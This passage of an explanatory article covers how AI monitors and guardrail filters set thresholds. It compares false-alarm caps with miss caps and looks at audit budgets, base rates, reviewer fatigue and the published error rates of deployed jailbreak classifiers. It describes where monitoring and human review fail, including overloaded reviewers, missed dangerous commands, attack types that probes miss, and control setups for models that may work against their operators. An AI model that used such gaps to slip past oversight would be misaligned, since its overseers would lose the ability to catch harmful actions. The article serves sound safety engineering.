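# Capping false alarms or capping misses: how audit budgets shape AI monitoring and what safety it can promise

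## What do a monitor's threshold, false alarms and misses mean?

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads what another AI system produces and gives each output or action a suspicion score, which is higher the more dangerous the item appears. Companies and researchers use monitors on chatbots, coding agents and other systems that call tools, send messages or edit files for a user. An imperfect monitor flags some harmless work, which is a false alarm, and fails to flag some harmful work, which is a miss. The threshold is the score above which an item sets off an alarm. An operator can raise it to reduce false alarms at the risk of more misses, or lower it to do the reverse.

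Operators commonly set the threshold in one of two ways. They can cap false alarms and catch as much harm as possible within that limit, or they can cap misses and keep false alarms as low as that limit allows.

### From a score to a flag

When a coding agent proposes to copy a folder to an outside server, the monitor reads the action and as much of the preceding transcript as its designers allow, then returns a score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three design choices: which part of the transcript it receives, which messages it scores, and how it turns its input into a number. The paper's monitors score on a scale from 1 to 10 and average several answers from the same model. Other researchers use a scale from 0 to 100. The monitor's instructions in *Back to Basics* (2026) define 0 as certainty that the agent did nothing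 suspicious, 50 as having no idea, and 100 as certainty that it did something unacceptable.

If the copying action scores 72, the monitor flags it at a threshold of 70 but lets it through at a threshold of 80.

A threshold can work with uncalibrated scores, so long as a higher score goes with a higher probability of bad behaviour, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) point out in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. *Back to Basics* suggests reading the score as the probability itself, which is much more than a threshold needs. Even if nine in ten items that score 72 are harmless, the monitor can still be useful, provided that items scoring 90 are more likely to be harmful.

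A flag has one of two consequences. The first is that a person reviews the item. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI runs such a monitor over its internal coding agents. The monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. False alarms take up reviewers' limited time. The audit budget is the number of flagged items they can examine in a given period.

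The second route uses a guardrail filter, a monitor that automatically blocks or allows an input or output. A false alarm makes a legitimate request fail, but the filter can act before damage occurs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies filters placed before irreversible steps, such as a bank transfer or an email, where a review half an hour later would be too late.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that a deployed guardrail filter often returns only a yes or no, or a coarse severity level, with no visible score. If the filter is built from a general-purpose language model, the operator then has to adjust its written instructions instead of a threshold, but the two possible errors are still false alarms and misses.

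The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one item, which can be a single action, a whole task or a conversation. Pramod and colleagues count whole transcripts, so one flag anywhere in a harmless transcript makes the entire transcript a false alarm. The same monitor would have a lower false-alarm rate if they counted each message separately.

### Counting the two errors

In this invented example, a monitor with a threshold of 70 scored 1,020 items. A later investigation established that 1,000 of them were harmless and 20 were harmful.

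| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless items | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Harmful items | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All items | 65 | 955 | 1,020 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The catch rate is one minus the miss rate, or 75%. Most papers call the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate or type I error, the miss rate the false-negative rate or type II error, and the catch rate the true-positive rate, recall or sensitivity.

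The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 20 out of 1,020, or about 2%. It doesn't affect either error rate, because each is calculated from only harmful or only harmless items, but it does affect the share of flags that are false. Of the 65 flags in the table, 50 are false, so a reviewer who opens one at random will find harmless work about three times in four, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%. At the same error rates, a larger share of flags would be false if harm were rarer.

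The share of harmful items in research data is a poor guide to their share in real use. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it, and one part of their benchmark contains 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. They therefore avoid the F1 score, a common summary of accuracy that changes with the share of harmful items, and report the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

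Now let the operator move the threshold while the monitor and the items stay as they are.

| Threshold | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items flagged | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 70 | 50 | 15 | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| 50 | 150 | 18 | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| 30 | 400 | 19 | 40% | 95% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold adds flags on both harmful and harmless items, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate rise together. Lowering it from 90 to 70 catches six more harmful items and adds 40 false alarms, while lowering it from 50 to 30 catches one more and adds 250. An operator who wants fewer misses without more false alarms therefore needs a better monitor.

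The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the set of all pairs of false-alarm rate and catch rate that a monitor reaches as its threshold moves. It comes from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell signals from noise. Flach (2016) shows in *ROC Analysis* how to draw the curve from a list of scored examples. The curve starts at the bottom left corner of a square. For each example, from the highest score to the lowest, it moves one step up if the example belongs to the class to be detected and one step right if it doesn't. In Flach's list, which has ten examples of each class, a threshold of 0.65 gives a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the catch rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 30%. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across. If the scores carried no information, the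 curve would be close to the diagonal.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, the AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. The AUC measures how well a monitor ranks items overall, but an operator runs the monitor at one threshold, often at the far left of the curve, where false alarms are few. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that read an AI agent's internal activations and ranked the agent's individual attempts at a task with an AUC of 0.92. At a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The sample is small, just short of the minimum of 40 cases that Gao had set, but it is enough to show that a high AUC does not guarantee a useful threshold.

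### Two rules for choosing the threshold

Write F(t) for the false-alarm rate at threshold t and M(t) for the miss rate. The catch rate is then 1 − M(t). The first rule is the false-alarm cap:

choose t to maximize 1 − M(t), subject to F(t) ≤ α

Here α is the highest false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. The second rule is the miss cap:

choose t to minimize F(t), subject to M(t) ≤ β

where β is the highest acceptable miss rate. Both rules pick a point on the same ROC curve. Among the four thresholds in the table above, a false-alarm cap of 5% selects 70 and yields a catch rate of 75%. A miss cap of 5% selects 30, and the operator must put up with false alarms on 40% of harmless items.

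Capping false alarms is a standard problem in statistics. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) states it in terms of hypothesis testing, where the Neyman–Pearson lemma describes the best possible test at a given cap. Researchers in AI control, who look for safe ways to use models that may be working against their operators, usually cap false alarms too. They often have a trusted monitor (typically a weaker model that the operators assume is not working against them) choose what people audit. Pramod and colleagues also cap false alarms in misuse monitoring, with α at 10%, arguing that a deployer can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

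Jawad and colleagues cap misses. They look for the guardrail filter that lets through the most harmless traffic while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen level. The share of harmless traffic that passes is 1 − F, so this is the same as minimizing false alarms. Ray uses the ROC curve to define the same quantity, the lowest false-alarm rate that any decision based on the score could achieve at each tolerated miss rate.

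A cap on either false alarms or misses does not limit the other error, which can be large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this for a false-alarm cap with COMPAS, a dataset used in research on predicting criminal reoffending.

### Letters and labels that change between papers

Papers on monitoring use α for different limits. In Gao's paper, and in that of Pramod and colleagues, α is the limit on false alarms, so α = 5% means that the monitor may flag at most one harmless item in twenty. Jawad and colleagues use α for the limit on missed attacks, so the same value means that the monitor may miss at most one attack in twenty. Their β is the probability with which a statistical bound may fail, not either error rate.

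The word "positive" is also ambiguous. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, treats harmful content as the positive class, so a false positive is safe content that the model labels unsafe. Most work on AI monitoring does the same. Tong and colleagues, however, note that the two class labels are arbitrary and can be switched, and they use "type I" for whichever error the user most wants to limit. In their medical example, the type I error is telling a cancer patient that she is healthy. Because they also equate the type I error with the false-positive rate, a missed cancer becomes a false positive. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* numbers the classes differently, assigning the type I error to class 1, while Tong and colleagues assign it to class 0.

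Checking an error rate's denominator is safer than relying on the letter or name a paper gives it. A rate that divides by the number of harmless items is a false-alarm rate, and one that divides by the number of harmful items is a miss rate.

### The calibration set and exchangeability

Both rules refer to the monitor's error rates on new items, which nobody knows in advance. The operator estimates these rates on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the developers kept out of the monitor's training and use to choose the threshold. Including these examples in training would make a threshold look safer than it is, because a classifier tends to do better on material it was trained on.

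Using a calibration set to draw conclusions about future items requires an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that calibration examples and future items could swap places without changing their joint distribution. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) describes this as the index of each variable being immaterial. Cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order of the same cards is equally likely. They are not independent, since drawing one ace makes a second less likely. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists such sampling without replacement from a finite set among the ways exchangeability can arise.

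*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) considers 20 exchangeable cases, each with a 1 in 20 chance of occupying any given position. The same reasoning applies to a monitor with 19 harmless calibration examples and one new harmless item, if all 20 are exchangeable and no two scores are equal. The new item then has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, the chance of a false alarm on the new item is therefore 5%, averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. This calculation requires no information about how the monitor works or how its scores are distributed.

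*WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI systems, explains this condition intuitively as the distribution of the data not changing over time. The condition is hard to meet. If a company calibrates its monitor on last spring's logs and then replaces its coding agent with a newer model, it has no assurance that the new agent's harmless work will receive the same scores as the old agent's. Scores could also shift if employees start asking the agent to do different work.

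For a miss cap, Ray assumes only that harmful calibration examples are exchangeable with the harmful actions the agent will later propose. The base rate of harm may therefore differ between calibration and deployment. This helps because calibration sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic does. But some guarantees require more than exchangeability. Gao's method guarantees with high probability that the false-alarm rate will stay under its cap for the particular calibration set the operator drew, which also requires the calibration items to be independent of one another.

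Exchangeability is easier to defend for harmless items than for harmful ones. An operator can collect harmless examples from last week's ordinary traffic, but harmful examples are scarce and often come from testers posing as attackers. The testers' examples are exchangeable with future attacks only to the extent that real attackers behave as the testers did.

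## Why does an audit budget become a cap on false alarms?

A reviewer has to open a flagged item to find out whether it is harmful, so a false alarm uses up an audit just as a correct flag does. An operator with a fixed number of audits therefore has to limit the number of flags. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so limiting flags amounts to limiting the false-alarm rate.

### From a number of audits to a rate

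Suppose a monitor scores N items in a day and a share p of them, the base rate, is harmful. As before, F is the false-alarm rate and M the miss rate. The harmless items produce N(1 − p)F flags and the harmful ones produce Np(1 − M), so the expected number of flags is

N × [(1 − p)F + p(1 − M)]

If reviewers can examine B items a day, this number must not exceed B. Solving for F gives

F ≤ [B/N − p(1 − M)] / (1 − p)

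When p is much smaller than B/N, the terms containing p hardly matter, and the condition becomes F ≤ B/N.

Suppose a company's coding agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, and its 20 reviewers can each audit 50 actions a day. Its budget is then 1,000 audits a day, which caps the false alarm rate at about 1,000/100,000, or 1%. If 10 of the actions are harmful, the exact cap is 0.990% for a monitor that catches all ten and just over 1% for a monitor that catches none. Using 1% as the cap exceeds the budget by at most ten flags a day.

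The simplified rule is convenient because the operator knows both B and N. The base rate and the catch rate, which are hard to measure before anyone has seen many attacks, have dropped out. (An operator can also skip the rate and audit the 1,000 highest-scoring actions each day.)

Harmful actions have to be rare compared with the audit budget, though, and even a small percentage may be too many. The next table uses the same 100,000 actions and 1,000 audits, and assumes the monitor catches every harmful action and reviewers use every audit.

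| Harmful actions a day | Base rate | Exact cap on false alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.90% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 100% |

At a base rate of 0.5%, the rule F ≤ B/N allows twice as many false alarms as the reviewers have time for.

### The base-rate argument

If ten actions a day are harmful, only about 1% of the flags are real even when the monitor catches all ten. Each reviewer opens 50 flags a day and so finds a harmful action once every two days on average. If the monitor catches only half of the harmful actions, that falls to once every four days.

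This reasoning entered computer security through intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in a system's activity logs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer who probably had other duties. A cap of 100 false alarms a day corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if the detector catches both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms are then real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. The catch rate matters much less, since at that false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of 100% only lowers the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor in the performance of intrusion detection.

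The mathematics is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson introduces with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

Axelsson's argument supports a much stricter cap than the audit budget does. Axelsson expected an officer who kept finding false alarms to start ignoring all alarms, even with enough time to investigate each one. If the company with the coding agents wanted half of its flags to be real, its monitor could raise only ten false alarms a day, which is a rate of 0.01% instead of 1%. Its 20 reviewers would then share 20 flags a day. If the company uses its whole audit budget instead, it relies on its reviewers to keep looking carefully when 99 flags in 100 are harmless.

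Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms operators will tolerate, and relied on studies of people running power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. Auditors whose whole job is to examine flags may be more patient, but that needs separate evidence.

### Actions, tasks and sessions

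The 1% cap counts each action separately. Counting this way is right if a reviewer can judge a flagged action by itself, but not if a flag means reading the entire task or stopping it.

Suppose a harmless task consists of n actions, each with false-alarm rate F. If false alarms on different actions are independent, the chance of at least one during the task is 1 − (1 − F)^n. Gao calculates that with a rate of 5% per action, this chance is 22.6% over five actions, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

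Independence is doubtful because the actions in a task share the same instructions and files, so a monitor that wrongly flags one may well wrongly flag the next. Without that assumption, the task-level rate can lie anywhere between F and nF, capped at 100%. It equals F when every action in the flagged tasks sets off an alarm, and nF when no task sets off more than one. A rate of 5% per action could therefore mean anything from 5% to 50% per ten-action task. Testing the monitor on more single actions doesn't narrow this range, so the operator has to count alarms by task.

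If the company's 100,000 actions make up 10,000 tasks of ten actions each, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per action flags between 100 and 1,000 harmless tasks a day, or about 960 if the alarms are independent. Reviewers can handle all of these if they need to read only the flagged actions. If they have to read the whole task, and this takes ten times as long, they can review only 100 tasks a day. The cap on the false-alarm rate per action then falls from 1% to about 0.1% if the alarms are independent, with the same staff and the same monitor.

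Anthropic faced this problem in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 actions from employees' real work. Anthropic acknowledges that even this rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if each false alarm ended the session. If false alarms were independent, a session of 100 such actions would have a 33% chance of at least one. Anthropic therefore lets the agent try another approach after a block and calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so most false alarms lead to one retry and take no human time.

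### How fixed is the budget?

A reviewer who does 50 audits in an eight-hour day has a little under ten minutes for each. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time needed to review one item properly, and C is the reviewer time available. If each flagged action needs 20 minutes, the company's 20 reviewers can audit only 480 a day, and the cap falls from 1% to 0.48%.

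Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions such as patent offices and courts, where outsiders decide how much work arrives. A company running its own agents has more control because it chooses both the number of agents and the threshold. If its traffic doubles while its staff stays the same, it can keep reviewers at 1,000 audits a day by halving the cap to 0.5%, but this lowers the catch rate.

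It can also leave the threshold alone and let the reviews get shorter or rarer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub, where contributors propose code changes and others review them. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Humans reviewed changes with traces of AI use less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than the AI-written code itself.

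Patent examination offers better evidence on what happens when reviewers have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners across 1.4 million US Patent Office applications as promotions reduced their time per application. In the field of artificial intelligence, for example, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at one of the lower pay grades to 23.4 hours at the highest grade in the study. When examiners' time fell by about half, their grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. Patent holders renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the additional patents were weaker.

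Easier applications are an unlikely explanation, because the study compares each examiner's work with their own earlier work, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. Some promotions also reduced supervision, but others changed only the time examiners were given.

A patent examiner who can't give a reason to reject an application must approve it, so lack of time pushes decisions towards approval. Auditors of AI actions would face the same pressure if an action counted as harmless until they showed otherwise. If they had to justify each clearance instead, lack of time might make them too strict.

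*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each case. In its simulations, safety is highest when the monitor escalates fewer actions than it could, and a monitor that escalates 500 actions a day can do worse than one that escalates five. The scores come from real data but the reviewer's fatigue is an assumption, so the company can't use the model to work out whether its own limit is 1,000 audits or 300. The model does show why the most audits that fit into a working day may be too many.

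### How well people detect rare harm

Psychologists have studied searches for rare targets for two decades, mostly with pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect.

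*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say there was none, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. They moved along the same ROC curve towards fewer false alarms and more misses, as if each had raised their threshold for reporting a target.

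Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners. But it doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The average effect may also be overestimated, since Caruso and colleagues saw signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts. The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, and auditors rarely get that feedback. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images and few went below 1%, so few have tested conditions like those of the company's auditors, for whom at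 most 1% of flags are real.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. An operator could imitate these bursts by planting known harmful actions among the flags. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting such items, but to measure whether human overseers catch them. Each planted item uses one audit, so planting 50 a day would use 5% of the company's budget and lower its cap to 0.95%.

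Judging an agent's action is a different task from finding a shape in a picture, and there is less evidence on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the display showed one clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each of the company's reviewers does 50 audits a day.

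Dedicated auditors would probably do better than these testers. The testers had coding to finish, weren't working on their own projects, and saw almost only harmless prompts, whereas auditors see actions that a monitor has already picked out. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces manual approval. Even so, the testers refused so few of the clearly dangerous commands that it is hard to assume a person who looks at a harmful action will recognize it.

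Asking reviewers how sure they are may not reveal the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defect. Their success varied greatly between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same.

### When flags arrive in bursts

The cap keeps the average number of flags within the budget, but reviewers must handle each day's actual number. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the company would exceed 1,000 flags on about half of all days. If false alarms were independent, aiming for 0.94% would keep the company within budget on about 19 days in 20. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, for instance when many agents start on an unfamiliar kind of work, so the company would need a wider margin.

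Harmful actions can cluster far more. Suppose one faulty agent repeats a harmful action until it accounts for 2,000 of the day's 100,000 actions, and the monitor catches 75% of them. The monitor then raises 1,500 real flags and 980 false alarms, although its false-alarm rate is still 1%. Reviewers can open only 1,000 of these 2,480 flags, which leaves a backlog of 1,480. The next day's ordinary flags fill the budget again, so the backlog remains until the company adds reviewers, raises the threshold or closes flags in groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organizations to set a maximum reviewer load beforehand and track how long items wait. Possible responses it lists include pausing low-priority agents and adding reviewers.

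A burst is also easier to notice than ten scattered actions. About 60% of the flags are now real, so a reviewer who opens them in random order will probably see a harmful action within the first two or three. Once the reviewer traces it to the faulty agent, the company can stop that agent and treat its 1,500 flags as one incident. Axelsson grouped log records similarly, estimating that an average intrusion leaves traces in about ten records and counting those as one event.

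## Why do guardrail filters cap misses, and do deployed ones follow that rule?

A guardrail filter blocks a flagged item without waiting for a person to review it, so an audit budget doesn't limit how many flags it can raise. That removes the main reason for capping false alarms, and some researchers argue that filters should cap misses instead. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published how they chose the thresholds for several of their filters, and they did not cap misses for the verdicts that reach users.

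### The argument for a miss cap

Jawad and colleagues start from the premise that a missed malicious request can expose the system behind the filter to an attack, while a wrongly blocked request mainly makes the system less useful. Suppose an agent reads a customer's email and can pay bills. If the filter lets through a message with hidden instructions to pay a stranger, the money may be gone before anyone checks. Blocking a genuine invoice would annoy the customer, who could still pay it by hand.

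Because of this asymmetry, the filter with the fewest mistakes overall may be a bad choice, especially when harm is rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmless and 20 harmful items, a threshold of 90 produces 10 false alarms and 11 misses, or 21 mistakes. A filter that blocks nothing makes only 20, all of them misses. An operator could correct for this by counting each miss more heavily, but that doesn't cap the miss rate.

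Existing tools that automatically write a filter's instructions look for the highest average score. Jawad and colleagues instead discard any instructions whose miss rate they cannot certify as below their cap, then compare how much harmless traffic the rest let through. If no candidate qualifies, their method returns nothing. They tested it on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), leaks of a system's own instructions and disclosure of sensitive information. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) also certify a limit on unsafe output, but the guardrail model itself scores the risk, so harm it fails to recognize isn't counted.

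A filter can meet any miss cap by blocking everything, so the argument for a miss cap holds only if the operator can tolerate the resulting false alarms. That depends on the filter and on who uses the system.

### How developers set their thresholds

Researchers who compare monitors often fix the false-alarm rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared how much harm they caught. Others fix neither error rate. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that reducing missed harm always leads to more false alarms, longer delays or worse answers, but they rank filters by a weighted F1 score. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters in their comparison.

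Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. They mainly target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two versions with opposite priorities. They prioritized catching jailbreaks over avoiding false alarms in the first, a prototype that outside testers were paid to attack. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate they call impractically high.

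For the second version, they tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one reading the user's input and the other the model's output. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits on false alarms:

- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat conversations
- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on longer WildChat conversations
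- at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a benchmark for detecting excessive refusals

This is a false-alarm cap with three limits instead of one.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) again fixed the false-alarm rate in the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set one classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They then built a two-stage version to save computation. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse.

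The two stages follow different rules. Cunningham and colleagues set the larger, second-stage classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. They set the smaller, first-stage classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks that Anthropic had collected from its own testing, and accepted the resulting false alarms. About 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. The first stage comes close to capping misses, although "the vast majority" is much looser than a certified limit.

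Google DeepMind used a weighted sum of the two errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized

50 × F + 5 × M

on validation data, where F is the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and M is the miss rate on short attack prompts. One additional percentage point of false alarms is therefore worth accepting only if it removes more than ten points of misses. Of the four thresholds in the invented example, this formula selects 90, where the false-alarm rate is 1% and the miss rate 55%. It favours few false alarms, but it doesn't cap either error.

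Kramár and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, first giving misses a weight of 1 and then raising it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the change raised false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and reduced misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. They also tried scoring probes with hard limits on false alarms but found the results confusing, because the score jumped when a probe crossed a limit.

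OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines what the first selects. A student's biology homework question could reach the second stage without being refused. This design could cap either false alarms or misses in the final verdict.

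In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused harmless ones less often. That result concerns the model's own answers, not a separate filter.

### The published error rates

The table gives the rates that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported, with the traffic or test data used to measure each. Dates are publication dates, except for the production system, which Anthropic ran on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

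| Filter | Traffic flagged or refused | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype, January 2025 | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | No submitted jailbreak answered all ten test questions |
| Sharma and colleagues, second version, January 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, against 14% without the filter |
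| Cunningham and colleagues, single classifier, January 2026 | 0.038% of production queries | 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 test queries |
| Cunningham and colleagues, two-stage version, January 2026 | 0.036% of production queries | 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 test queries |
| Cunningham and colleagues, production system, December 2025 | 0.05% of production queries | 1 serious vulnerability in 198,000 test queries |
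| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe, January 2026 | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts in a test set | Missed 8.6% of short attack prompts in a test set |

These rates measure different things. Anthropic's production figures include correct refusals, so they slightly overstate false alarms. The 0.38-point increase comes from a filter that covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-alarm rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. Google DeepMind's figures come from test prompts, so they don't measure how often the probes flag Gemini's users.

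Cunningham and colleagues compare their production system's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which overstates how much the new design contributed to the improvement. When they rebuilt the older design and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. The single classifier and the two-stage version both refused less than the final system. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs only about one-fortieth of the single classifier's computing.

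The evidence on misses is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues count a serious vulnerability when one jailbreak gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They divide the number of vulnerabilities by all the testers' queries, including failed attempts, so the result is not a miss rate. The counts are also small. At the two-stage version's rate, testers would have found one or two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one in the production system doesn't show that it is safer than the two-stage version.

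### What predicts the choice of rule

Anthropic prioritized catching attacks in one version of its classifiers and capped false alarms in the next. It then used both approaches in a two-stage filter. A developer can therefore set a guardrail filter's threshold by capping either false alarms or misses. The choice depends largely on who bears the burden of a flag, whether a miss can be corrected, and whether the developer can obtain representative harmful examples.

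The consequences of a flag explain Anthropic's choices well. A flag from the small first classifier uses some computing, and the user never notices it. A flag from the second stops the user's conversation. If a service had a million conversations a day, refusing 44% would affect 440,000 of them, while refusing 0.38% would affect 3,800. Sharma and colleagues list a low false-alarm rate among the requirements for deployment because false alarms frustrate legitimate users. Jawad and colleagues worked with datasets, where a high false-alarm rate doesn't drive customers away.

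Reversibility also matters, but a single miss does not always lead to severe harm. Anthropic would have a strong reason to cap misses on weapons questions if it did, but Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the many questions involved in making such a weapon. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten test questions. If a project had ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

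That calculation is only illustrative, because an attacker can retry and some steps are easier than others. It fails completely if one jailbreak works on every question, which is why Anthropic pays testers to look for universal jailbreaks. But a long series of questions also gives a company time to notice. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports OpenAI's view that misusing ChatGPT Agent for a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions, which makes detection and intervention feasible. A fraudulent bank transfer doesn't allow that time. The argument for capping misses is therefore stronger when a filter guards irreversible actions, like those in Ray's work, than when it guards a single answer in a long exchange.

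A miss cap also needs harmful examples that resemble future attacks, because a filter's miss rate can vary widely by type of attack. At the same threshold, Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, 8.6% of plain short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It would meet a 5% miss cap on only the first group.

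The false-alarm rate varied too, from 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts to 11.5% on long, harmless conversations about security. But Google can use its own traffic to measure how common each kind of harmless request is, which it cannot do for future attacks.

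## What happens to one monitor when the capped error is switched?

Suppose the company with the coding agents keeps its monitor but caps misses at 1% instead of capping false alarms. The monitor still gives each action the same score, so only the threshold changes. The resulting false alarm rate depends on how well the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

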